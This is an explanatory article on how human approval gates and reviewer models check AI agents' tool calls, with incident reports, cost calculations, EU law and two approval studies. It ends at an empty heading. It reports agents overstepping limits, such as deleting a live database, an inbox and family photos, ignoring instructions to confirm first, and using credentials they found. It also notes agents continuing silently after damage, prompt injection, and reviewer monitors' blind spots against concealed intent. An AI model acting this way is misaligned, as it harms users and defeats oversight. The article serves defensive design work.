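# Human approval and second-model review of consequential actions by AI agents

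## How approval gates and second-model review work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. The tools may include a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a web browser or an email account, so the agent can delete files, send messages and spend money. Some of these actions are irreversible. Two safeguards can stop a harmful action before it happens. An approval gate is the point at which software holds an action until a person, the approver, allows or denies it. In second-model review, the software asks a reviewer model whether to allow the action. The reviewer model is a separate model call that takes no part in the task. The model that proposes and carries out the actions is called the acting model.

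Institutions that handle weapons or money have long required two people to make consequential decisions. Missile launch crews work under a two-person rule. In banking, a "maker" creates a payment request and a separate "checker" approves it, as Kayhan (2024) explains on Citigroup's website. SPARTA's *AC-3(2)*, a security control for spacecraft operators, also calls for dual authorisation of privileged commands.

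Developers who review an agent's approval requests make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and their attention declines as the requests pile up, which engineers call approval fatigue. This fatigue is a large part of why vendors have turned to reviewer models. OpenAI released one for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In August Anthropic made one the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

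### The path of one tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. When an application gives the model a list of tools, the model can answer with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. OpenAI's developer guide describes an exchange in which the application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application's own code executes it, and the application sends the output back so that the model can reply or make another call. Because the application controls execution, it can change or block a tool call before running it, so a check belongs between the call's arrival and its execution.

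Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. Local branches exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches sit on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

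Listing branches changes nothing, so software can let that call run without review. The software first checks the deletion against the standing rules. An allow rule lets a kind of action run without review, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule sends it to a person. Claude Code tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. A user who once saved a rule allowing every command in git, the program that manages the branches, has in effect already approved the deletion. If the rule allows only `git log`, which displays history, the deletion goes on to the next check.

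If no rule matches, the command may still be restricted by a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. By default, Codex lets the agent read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but gives it no network access. Deleting a branch on a server needs the network, so the agent has to request permission to run the command outside the sandbox. Codex sends a command to review only if it must run outside the sandbox, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex reviewer. Claude Code can sort actions without a sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, its software approves read-only actions and most edits in the working folder without consulting the reviewer model, and sends nearly everything else to that model.

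The reviewer model now receives the proposed command with parts of the conversation and returns a decision. According to Anthropic, it would refuse because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised this action, a narrower question than whether the action serves the user's goal. Tidying up branches serves that goal, but nobody authorised a batch deletion on a shared server.

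The agent can continue the task after a refusal. The software returns the reason with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. The agent might then show the user the list of branches and ask which ones to delete. If the user names them, the reviewer can treat the reply as consent. Claude Code's documentation says the message must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and by default the consent covers only that action, not later ones. Once the user has consented, the reviewer allows the call and the software deletes the branches.

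Sometimes the decision is escalated to a person. Claude Code escalates after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. Without a reviewer model, every call that the rules and the sandbox leave undecided goes straight to the approver. For a shell command, Claude Code shows the approver a short description, the command, and a choice between yes, no, and yes with no further questions about commands of this kind. The last option saves an allow rule, which allows later calls of the same kind without showing them to the approver.

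Anthropic's toolkit for building agents uses much the same sequence. Anthropic describes six stages for a tool request: hooks (scripts the developer supplies), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function, written by the developer, that returns a decision. Designers also have to decide what happens when a check gives no answer. Claude Code denies an action if the reviewing server returns no verdict.

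Most actions never reach the reviewer model. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The proportions depend on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is.

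### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, meaning that it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, such as treating a shared branch as its own. Prompt injection may divert it from the user's task through instructions that someone planted in a file or web page. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this last case in practice. It tuned its reviewer to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of both from internal testing.

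Any of the four causes could produce the command that deletes the remote branches. Anthropic argues that the cause matters little to the defence, because blocking the action works in every case. This holds when the harm is visible in the single action, but how visible it is varies a good deal with the cause.

Second-model review is well suited to catching overeager actions, since the reviewer can compare the proposed command with the user's request. The comparison is still hard. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

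Ideally, a check against honest mistakes brings in a fact that the acting model lacks. A human approver may know that a colleague is still using the branch the agent is about to delete. A reviewer model usually won't know this, and Claude Code uses a cruder test instead. By default, its reviewer blocks the deletion of any resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. This should stop many mistakes about ownership without anyone identifying the owner, but it also blocks some harmless deletions.

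A reviewer can detect prompt injection when it leads to an action unrelated to the user's request. If a planted instruction causes the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can refuse the transfer without having read the page that contained the instruction. An injected action that resembles the user's task is harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

Checking actions one at a time protects least against a model with a goal of its own. Such a check can stop an openly destructive command whatever the motive, but Trębacz and colleagues state that their reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Problems can also build up over a long run of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways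 the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and made changes before restoring it, including adding monitoring of whole runs.

### Instructions and enforced gates

A user can also tell the agent to ask first. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, had told her agent "Confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. Such an instruction is only text in the model's input. It influences what the model proposes often enough to be useful, but if the model proposes the deletion anyway, nothing stops the tool call from running. A gate acts on the call after the model has produced it, so it works even when the model has ignored or forgotten the instruction. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries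 to do.

Users of Claude Code can also set a boundary in conversation. If a user writes "don't push" (that is, don't send changes to the server), the reviewer model blocks any push until the user lifts the boundary. This is stronger than an instruction to the agent alone, because a separate check applies it. It is weaker than a deny rule, because the boundary exists only as a message that the reviewer rereads at each check. When a session grows long, the software condenses the earlier conversation, and the message can be lost. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

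Even a deny rule blocks only the commands it matches. Claude Code's rules for shell commands compare text, and a command written differently can run the same program, so the documentation warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A sandbox restricts the files and networks a command can reach once it runs, however the command is written. The server that hosts the repository can also refuse changes to protected branches, whatever the settings on the user's machine.

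### Checking an action and checking finished work

The checks described so far happen before the agent acts. The user can also let the agent work and review the result. In one Claude Code mode, the agent edits files in its folder without asking, and the user then compares the changes line by line with the previous version. This is easier to judge in one respect, because the user sees the whole change rather than a fragment. But the agent has already acted by then, so this kind of review suits edits to files whose earlier versions survive. It cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted branch if nobody kept a copy.

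The same limit applies when an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent. Claude Code's reviewer checks the second agent's work after it finishes. By then the second agent's actions have already run, so if the reviewer finds a problem, the software can only attach a warning to that agent's report.

Programmers have a practice that combines the two. The agent works on its own branch and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the finished change into the shared code. A person reviews the complete work before it affects anyone else. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe runs its agents this way, with the reviewer model checking actions as they come and engineers receiving finished pull requests. By default, Claude Code's reviewer also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

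### Catch rate, miss rate and false-block rate

Any check, human or model, can err by letting a harmful action through or by stopping a harmless one. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the check stops, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the check stops. Developers often report the catch rate as recall, the miss rate as the false-negative rate and the false-block rate as the false-positive rate.

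Suppose that a reviewer model judges 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All actions | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the miss rate is 20%. The false-block rate is only 199 out of 9,950, or 2%, but harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that about five out of every six stops are false alarms. If each stop went to a person, that person would mostly be looking at harmless commands. A stricter reviewer would probably catch more than 40 of the harmful actions, but it would also block more than 199 of the harmless ones.

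A high approval rate is not evidence that a reviewer catches harmful actions. This reviewer allows 97.6% of the actions it reviews, but one that allowed everything would have a 100% approval rate and a false-block rate of zero while missing every harmful action.

The denial rate also depends on which actions are counted. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer denied seven actions, which is about 1% of the 720 that reached it and 0.07% of all 10,000. Neither figure covers harm that an agent does inside the sandbox, because those actions never come up for review. A miss rate measured at the reviewer omits them for the same reason.

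## Deciding which actions must stop for review

Whoever sets up a gate has to decide in advance which kinds of action must stop there for review. The damage that agents have already caused is a good place to start.

### Reports of file damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public bug reports for software projects, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 flaws with no demonstrated damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand,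 had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, actions ran because the user had approved them automatically, for example by switching on "YOLO mode", which turns the prompts off. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Some reports are counted in both groups.

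More prompts would probably not have helped the users in the first group. Zhong and colleagues found that people accept the risk of YOLO mode to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Strict rules can also lead people to turn off protections. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, switched off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

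These figures are shares of reports, so they don't measure how often an agent does damage per thousand commands, since nobody files a report about a harmless command. Bug trackers also attract complaints about software, which may partly explain why 218 reports involve faults in the software around the model and only 168 involve the model's own errors. The reports are more useful for describing the harm. Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise corrupting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, the damage was at least partly unrecoverable in 40% of cases and easy for users to undo in 31%. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a designer can't count on the agent to notice the damage and report it.

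### Three incidents and their faults

PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, lost its live database in 2026 because an AI agent could delete it without anyone's confirmation. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it used an access token with far broader permissions than its intended purpose required, and deleted a storage volume with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. He wrote that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

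In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Press reports said that PocketOS had restored only a partial backup and that gaps remained. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered all the data in the database, and that deletions through either route now take effect after 48 hours.

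A successful trial on a small task gives little assurance that an agent will stop for review during a long one. Summer Yue relied only on an instruction telling her agent to check with her. This worked on a small set of emails, so she gave the agent her whole inbox. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, the inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction when the long session was condensed. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's input and 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction.

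The venture capitalist Nick Davidov gave permission for a deletion without seeing what it would cover. He asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete "temporary office files". It deleted over 15,000 family photos, as NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported. In the agent's account, which Futurism quotes from a screenshot, its script had run a forced delete on a folder it mistook for something else. The command bypassed the Trash, from which Davidov could have restored the photos himself. Apple's support staff helped him recover them through a feature of the company's online storage. Davidov had approved deleting a kind of file, but the command acted on a folder. A request that showed the folder's path and the number of files in it would have given him a chance to notice the mistake.

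### Criteria for stopping an action

Reversibility matters most, and it can't be judged from the name of an action alone. On Railway, a volume deleted through the website could be restored, but one deleted through the API could not. Deleting a photo is a minor matter if it goes to the Trash. A designer has to ask whether someone could restore the earlier state after a specific command, how long that would take, and whether anyone would notice in time.

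Actions that affect other people should stop for review even when the user is confident, because the people who would bear the loss can't see the session. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

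Users may be unable to undo a purchase or a publication, because a seller may refuse a refund and someone may copy a post before its author takes it down. Publication is easy to overlook when it is only a step in a larger task. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent trying to share a script for debugging prepared to upload it to an outside code-sharing service. The upload would have helped with the task, but the user might have considered the script confidential.

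Access to private data is a separate criterion because an action can do harm without changing anything. An agent in the same log got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Every step of such a search is read-only, so a gate that stops only changes would allow the whole search, and the exposure can't be undone once a secret has reached the agent's input.

The remaining criterion is whether the user's request covers the exact target of the action. The other criteria assess how much harm the action could do, and a gate needs to check both harm and permission. The reviewer model described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. A request to "clean up old branches" gives the agent a goal but doesn't specify which branches to delete. Anthropic's reviewer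 treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

An action may need to stop for review even when it is clearly authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) separates what the task authorises from what the person prefers. If a user asks an assistant to book a ride to the airport, the task requires spending money, but the user may still want to see the price first. A gate that stops only unauthorised actions would let the booking go through without showing the user the price.

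A designer can also change an action so that it no longer has to stop for review. Railway did this by delaying deletions. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, keeps all of an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. It interrupts the user only for accesses that nobody could undo, such as reading a private key. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them. YoloFS covers only files, so emails and purchases still need review.

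### The criteria in Claude Code

Claude Code in effect sorts actions into three tiers and sends only the third to its reviewer model. The first tier is read-only tools. The second is edits inside the project folder, which skip review because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps a project's earlier versions. The third includes shell commands, web requests, outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine. The software can sort actions by tool and location alone, with almost no computation, and leaves the finer judgements to the reviewer.

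Exceptions correct the sorting where it is too crude. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software prompts the user for approval the first time the agent uses its file tools to read outside the working folders in an interactive session. The reviewer checks writes to certain protected files, even inside the project. Allow rules cannot approve a command that the software recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's home folder. The software also suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run.

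In the third tier the reviewer works from a long list of default rules. The table sets some of them against the criteria.

| Criterion | Blocked by default | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Discarding changes that the user has not yet saved to version control | Editing files in the working folder |
| Effect on others | A command on a shared cluster that reaches beyond the resource the user named | Deleting the exact jobs the agent created earlier in the session |
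| Publication | Posting a link that itself carries the content to a public sharing service, unless the user named that service | Opening a pull request that matches the user's request |
| Private data | Printing a live password or token into a file | Sending a stored credential to the service it belongs to |
| Exact target | A forced delete of a folder whose name the reviewer cannot work out from the conversation | The same delete with the full path written out, if no other rule forbids it |

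The published list is about software work and has no rule for ordinary purchases, so someone building an agent that shops or books travel would have to add one.

Some of these rules depend on facts that the command does not contain. For example, `git reset --hard` destroys work only if the folder holds unsaved changes, so Claude Code checks for them before such a command runs and passes the result to the reviewer. This check takes little work and makes judgements about reversibility more accurate. Designers of other gates could do the same, for example by looking up how many people would receive an email or how many rows a database command would delete.

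The boundary between the tiers also changes over time. When Anthropic described the reviewer in March 2026, its default rules blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. The current documentation allows a push to any ordinary branch of the repository the user is working in, including the main one, as long as the contents pass certain checks. Users who want a person to see each push can add an ask rule.

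OpenAI sets limits on Codex by individual command and by destination. Codex can view and list pull requests outside the sandbox without approval, but this permission does not cover the same program's other commands, such as merging pull requests. Codex may contact the addresses OpenAI expects it to need, can't contact those on a blocked list, and must request approval for unfamiliar ones.

The second tier is based on the assumption that edits inside a project are easy to reverse, which isn't always true. Version control doesn't track files the user has set it to ignore, and these often hold passwords. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that overwrote credential files, changed the editor's security settings and discarded unsaved work, all within the project folder. Harmful edits like these may never reach a reviewer.

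### Labelling tools by consequence

An agent that works across email, calendars, shops and banks may have hundreds of tools from different suppliers. Users often cannot tell what a tool does from its name, and few could write a rule for each one. One solution is to label every tool by its consequences and let the user choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each consequence. A single rule such as "never spend money" then covers every tool that can spend money.

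Yan built a program that does this for tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. When the agent discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and accepted inputs. It then labels what the tool does (read, delete, send, spend and so on), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's environment. A tool can have several labels, and when several rules match, the strictest applies. If the classification is uncertain or invalid, the program prompts the user.

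To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each of the 120. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test. The model matched the people's label for the main action on 90% of those 100 tools, but matched their full set of labels on only 69%. A missing label can prevent a rule from being enforced. For example, if a booking tool also charges the user's card but the model labels it only as "create", a rule against spending will not apply to it.

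Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered, and stopped 4% of the tools they should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

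Yan deliberately chose hard cases, so the error rate for ordinary tools is probably lower. But the test used honest tool descriptions, and a supplier could write a misleading one. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. It would be sensible to let the model propose labels and have a person check the labels for tools that can spend, send or delete. Unlike approving calls, this check is needed only once per tool.

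Labels also describe what a tool can do in general, and some tools can do almost anything. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume came from a general-purpose program for sending web requests. Labeling the shell as a tool that runs commands would not distinguish that request from a harmless command. For such tools, the check has to be based on the individual call.

The "ask" setting postpones the decision about what to permit until the approval prompt appears. Yan had 35 people without a professional software background write rules for four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information), and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

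### When a review is worth its cost

The criteria pick out the actions that might deserve a stop. Whether a stop pays for itself depends on how likely the harm is, how much the loss would be, and how good the reviewer is at catching it. A review is worthwhile when

p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × f × b

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, c the catch rate, L the loss if the harm occurs, r the cost of the review, f the false-block rate, and b the cost of one false block. The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent. The right side is what the review costs, including the harmless work it holds up.

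Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and the approver catches 13.6% of harmful actions. The next section examines this rate, which was measured among people answering approval requests. The expected benefit of review is 0.001 × 0.136 × $50,000, or $6.80. If the approver spends 16 seconds on the request and their time costs $90 an hour, the review costs $0.40. For a $500 loss, the expected benefit falls to about $0.07, and the review costs nearly six times what it saves.

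False blocks raise the possible loss needed to justify a review. If the approver wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions, and each refusal wastes five minutes ($7.50), these refusals add about $0.15 to the average cost of a review. Under these assumptions, a human review is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds roughly $4,000. If the approver caught half of the harmful actions, that threshold would fall to about $1,100, so better approval requests can justify reviewing more actions.

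Using a reviewer model changes the calculation because each check costs so little. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs one cent, catches half of the harmful actions, and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that a false block costs only ten cents, since the agent can usually find another way without waiting for anyone. The threshold is then about $21. This is a reason to have a model check a wide range of actions and reserve human review for the costly ones.

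It also makes sense to show people the actions that a model has flagged. In the previous section's invented example, one in six actions that the reviewer stopped was harmful. At that rate, a person with the same 13.6% catch rate prevents an expected loss of about $11 on a $500 action, well above the cost of looking. Fewer of the actions that the model allows are harmful, so a human check of them is worth its cost only when the possible loss is larger.

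Designers seldom know p, and a general figure such as 1 in 1,000 hides large differences between actions such as listing files and changing a live database. It is better to estimate p separately for each kind of action, from logs if they exist. L should be the loss that remains after recovery. Railway's 48-hour delay is therefore more useful than many approval prompts, because it reduces L for every deletion that someone notices in time. A leaked medical record or a lost family photo has no obvious price, so a designer may reasonably require a stop for harms like these regardless of the calculation.

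The formula also assumes that reviews do not affect one another. If approval fatigue sets in, an additional prompt lowers c for all the others. A prompt that only breaks even under the formula then does more harm than good, so the designer should leave it out.

### What the law requires of a person

In some settings, the law partly determines which actions need human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so a coding agent does not qualify merely because it can delete a database. The category includes many systems that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits, and certain safety components of regulated products.

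Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and there is no general requirement that a person approve every action in advance.

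The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The user of such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

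These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

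Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is in the high-risk category. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

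A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human approves it. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agent that screens applications therefore needs an approver who examines the case and can reach a different result.

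## What people catch when they are asked to approve

In two experiments published in August 2026, people reviewed an agent's requests, which included some actions they ought to refuse. They refused 13.6% of those actions in one experiment, which is the catch rate used in the cost calculation above, and more than half in the other.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

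Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's reviewer model blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. In 800 cases the model blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the model allowed, so both checks stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added little more than half a percentage point to what the model caught alone.

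The testers also refused less often later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this drop, but only a small part of the overall failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic also doesn't say how the study chose when to show the dangerous prompt. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the timing was random, the late group may have contained more people who never read closely.

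Anthropic sells the reviewer model in this comparison, and it published the result in the announcement that made the model the default. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which makes the result more credible, but the announcement omits the list of dangerous commands and the number of harmless requests that the testers and the model refused in the same sessions. Without those false-block rates, the catch rates don't show how well either the testers or the model distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. It is also unclear how much experience the participants had with shell commands, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart.

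The bigger limitation is that the experiment measured how people click through prompts in somebody else's test environment, so 13.6% is not an estimate of the catch rate for an engineer who reads each command before it touches a live database. Anthropic's engineers made this distinction in March, when they wrote that switching to the reviewer model is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

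Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer model. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval on because their work is riskier.

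### Seven oversteps in a simulated day

Yan studied 113 US residents who don't work in software, each paid $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, with tasks that included clearing an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages. Every approval request described the action in plain language and gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

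One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model had already allowed eight of the actions and escalated the other ten. A third group of 35 wrote the standing rules described in the previous section and saw a prompt only when their rule for an action's category was "ask".

People who decided every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The group with model triage blocked 53.9%, and the group that wrote its own rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment for the action and the order of presentation, the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less than the people who decided everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than the triage group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The people who decided everything also blocked more of the necessary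 actions, 5.9% compared with 3% in the triage group.

The table shows the share of prompts people approved for each overreaching action. The last column includes only people whose rule was "ask".

| Overreaching action | Deciding every action | Model triage | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
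| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Calling the airport does little harm, and a reasonable person might welcome it. The same is true to some extent of the insurance and the lounge pass. If we leave out the airport call, the people who decided everything blocked 68% of the remaining actions and the triage group blocked 60%. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, so blocking one kept the assistant to its task but did not necessarily prevent damage. Approving the timesheet deletion is harder to excuse, because nobody had asked for it and the request described it as permanent. More than a third of the people in each group approved it.

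In the group with its own rules, most of the overreach went through because people approved it. Of the 245 overreaching actions these participants faced, "ask" rules sent 199 to a prompt, and people approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more, and "never" rules stopped 31. Some participants had said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular kind of action on its own. In 56 cases such an action later came up as a prompt, and they approved it in 24. They may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details, but they weren't asked for them.

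Participants in all three groups felt in control, and their ratings of control, effort, understanding and uncertainty did not differ reliably between the rule-writers and either of the other groups. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown that one arrangement protected people less. This may be because people do not always notice when their oversight slackens. In preliminary interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, 12 people could describe how their oversight had slackened but had not necessarily noticed it happening.

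Yan ran the study with independent funding and registered the main analyses in advance. The study's weak point is recruitment. After the first 100 submissions, Yan assigned new participants only to the group with its own rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. More than half of that group joined without random assignment and could have differed from the other participants. Yan repeated the analysis on the original random sample, which had 94 people after exclusions, only 16 of them in the group with its own rules. The gap between those 16 and the people who decided everything was 25 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). The late recruits evidently didn't create the difference, but its size is uncertain because the group was so small.

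The study also cannot show that writing rules makes people careless, because the groups differed in when they decided, how many requests they saw and which ones. It was limited to a single scripted day with an imaginary bank account.

### When the model is right and the person approves

Many designers have the triage group's arrangement in mind when they propose that a model should handle routine actions and a person the exceptions. The model escalated all seven overreaching actions, but it could not block them itself. Yan's participants answered 308 prompts about those seven actions and approved 142, or 46.1%.

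The triage also made the human job easier by cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 and raising the share that went beyond the task from 39% to 70%. Yet the people who saw only the triaged requests had an approval rate six points higher than those who saw every request. If people approve bad actions mainly because harmless ones wear them down, the triage group should have been stricter. With samples this small, the gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that triage improved people's decisions.

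One plausible reason is that the prompt left out the most useful fact, which was that the action fell outside what the user had asked for. Participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but each request carried the same neutral description as in the other groups. They might have refused more often if the request had explained the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests changes of this kind with 80 volunteers, as the next section describes.

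Giving the model the final say, by treating every escalation as a refusal, would have stopped all the overreach. It would also have blocked the three other actions the model escalated, which were necessary and included the $35 ride to the airport.

The 89% in the coding experiment refers to commands that Claude Code's reviewer initially blocked. In actual use, the user can still approve a blocked command, and if users do so as readily as Yan's participants did, fewer than 89% of the commands will stay blocked.

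### Why the two catch rates differ

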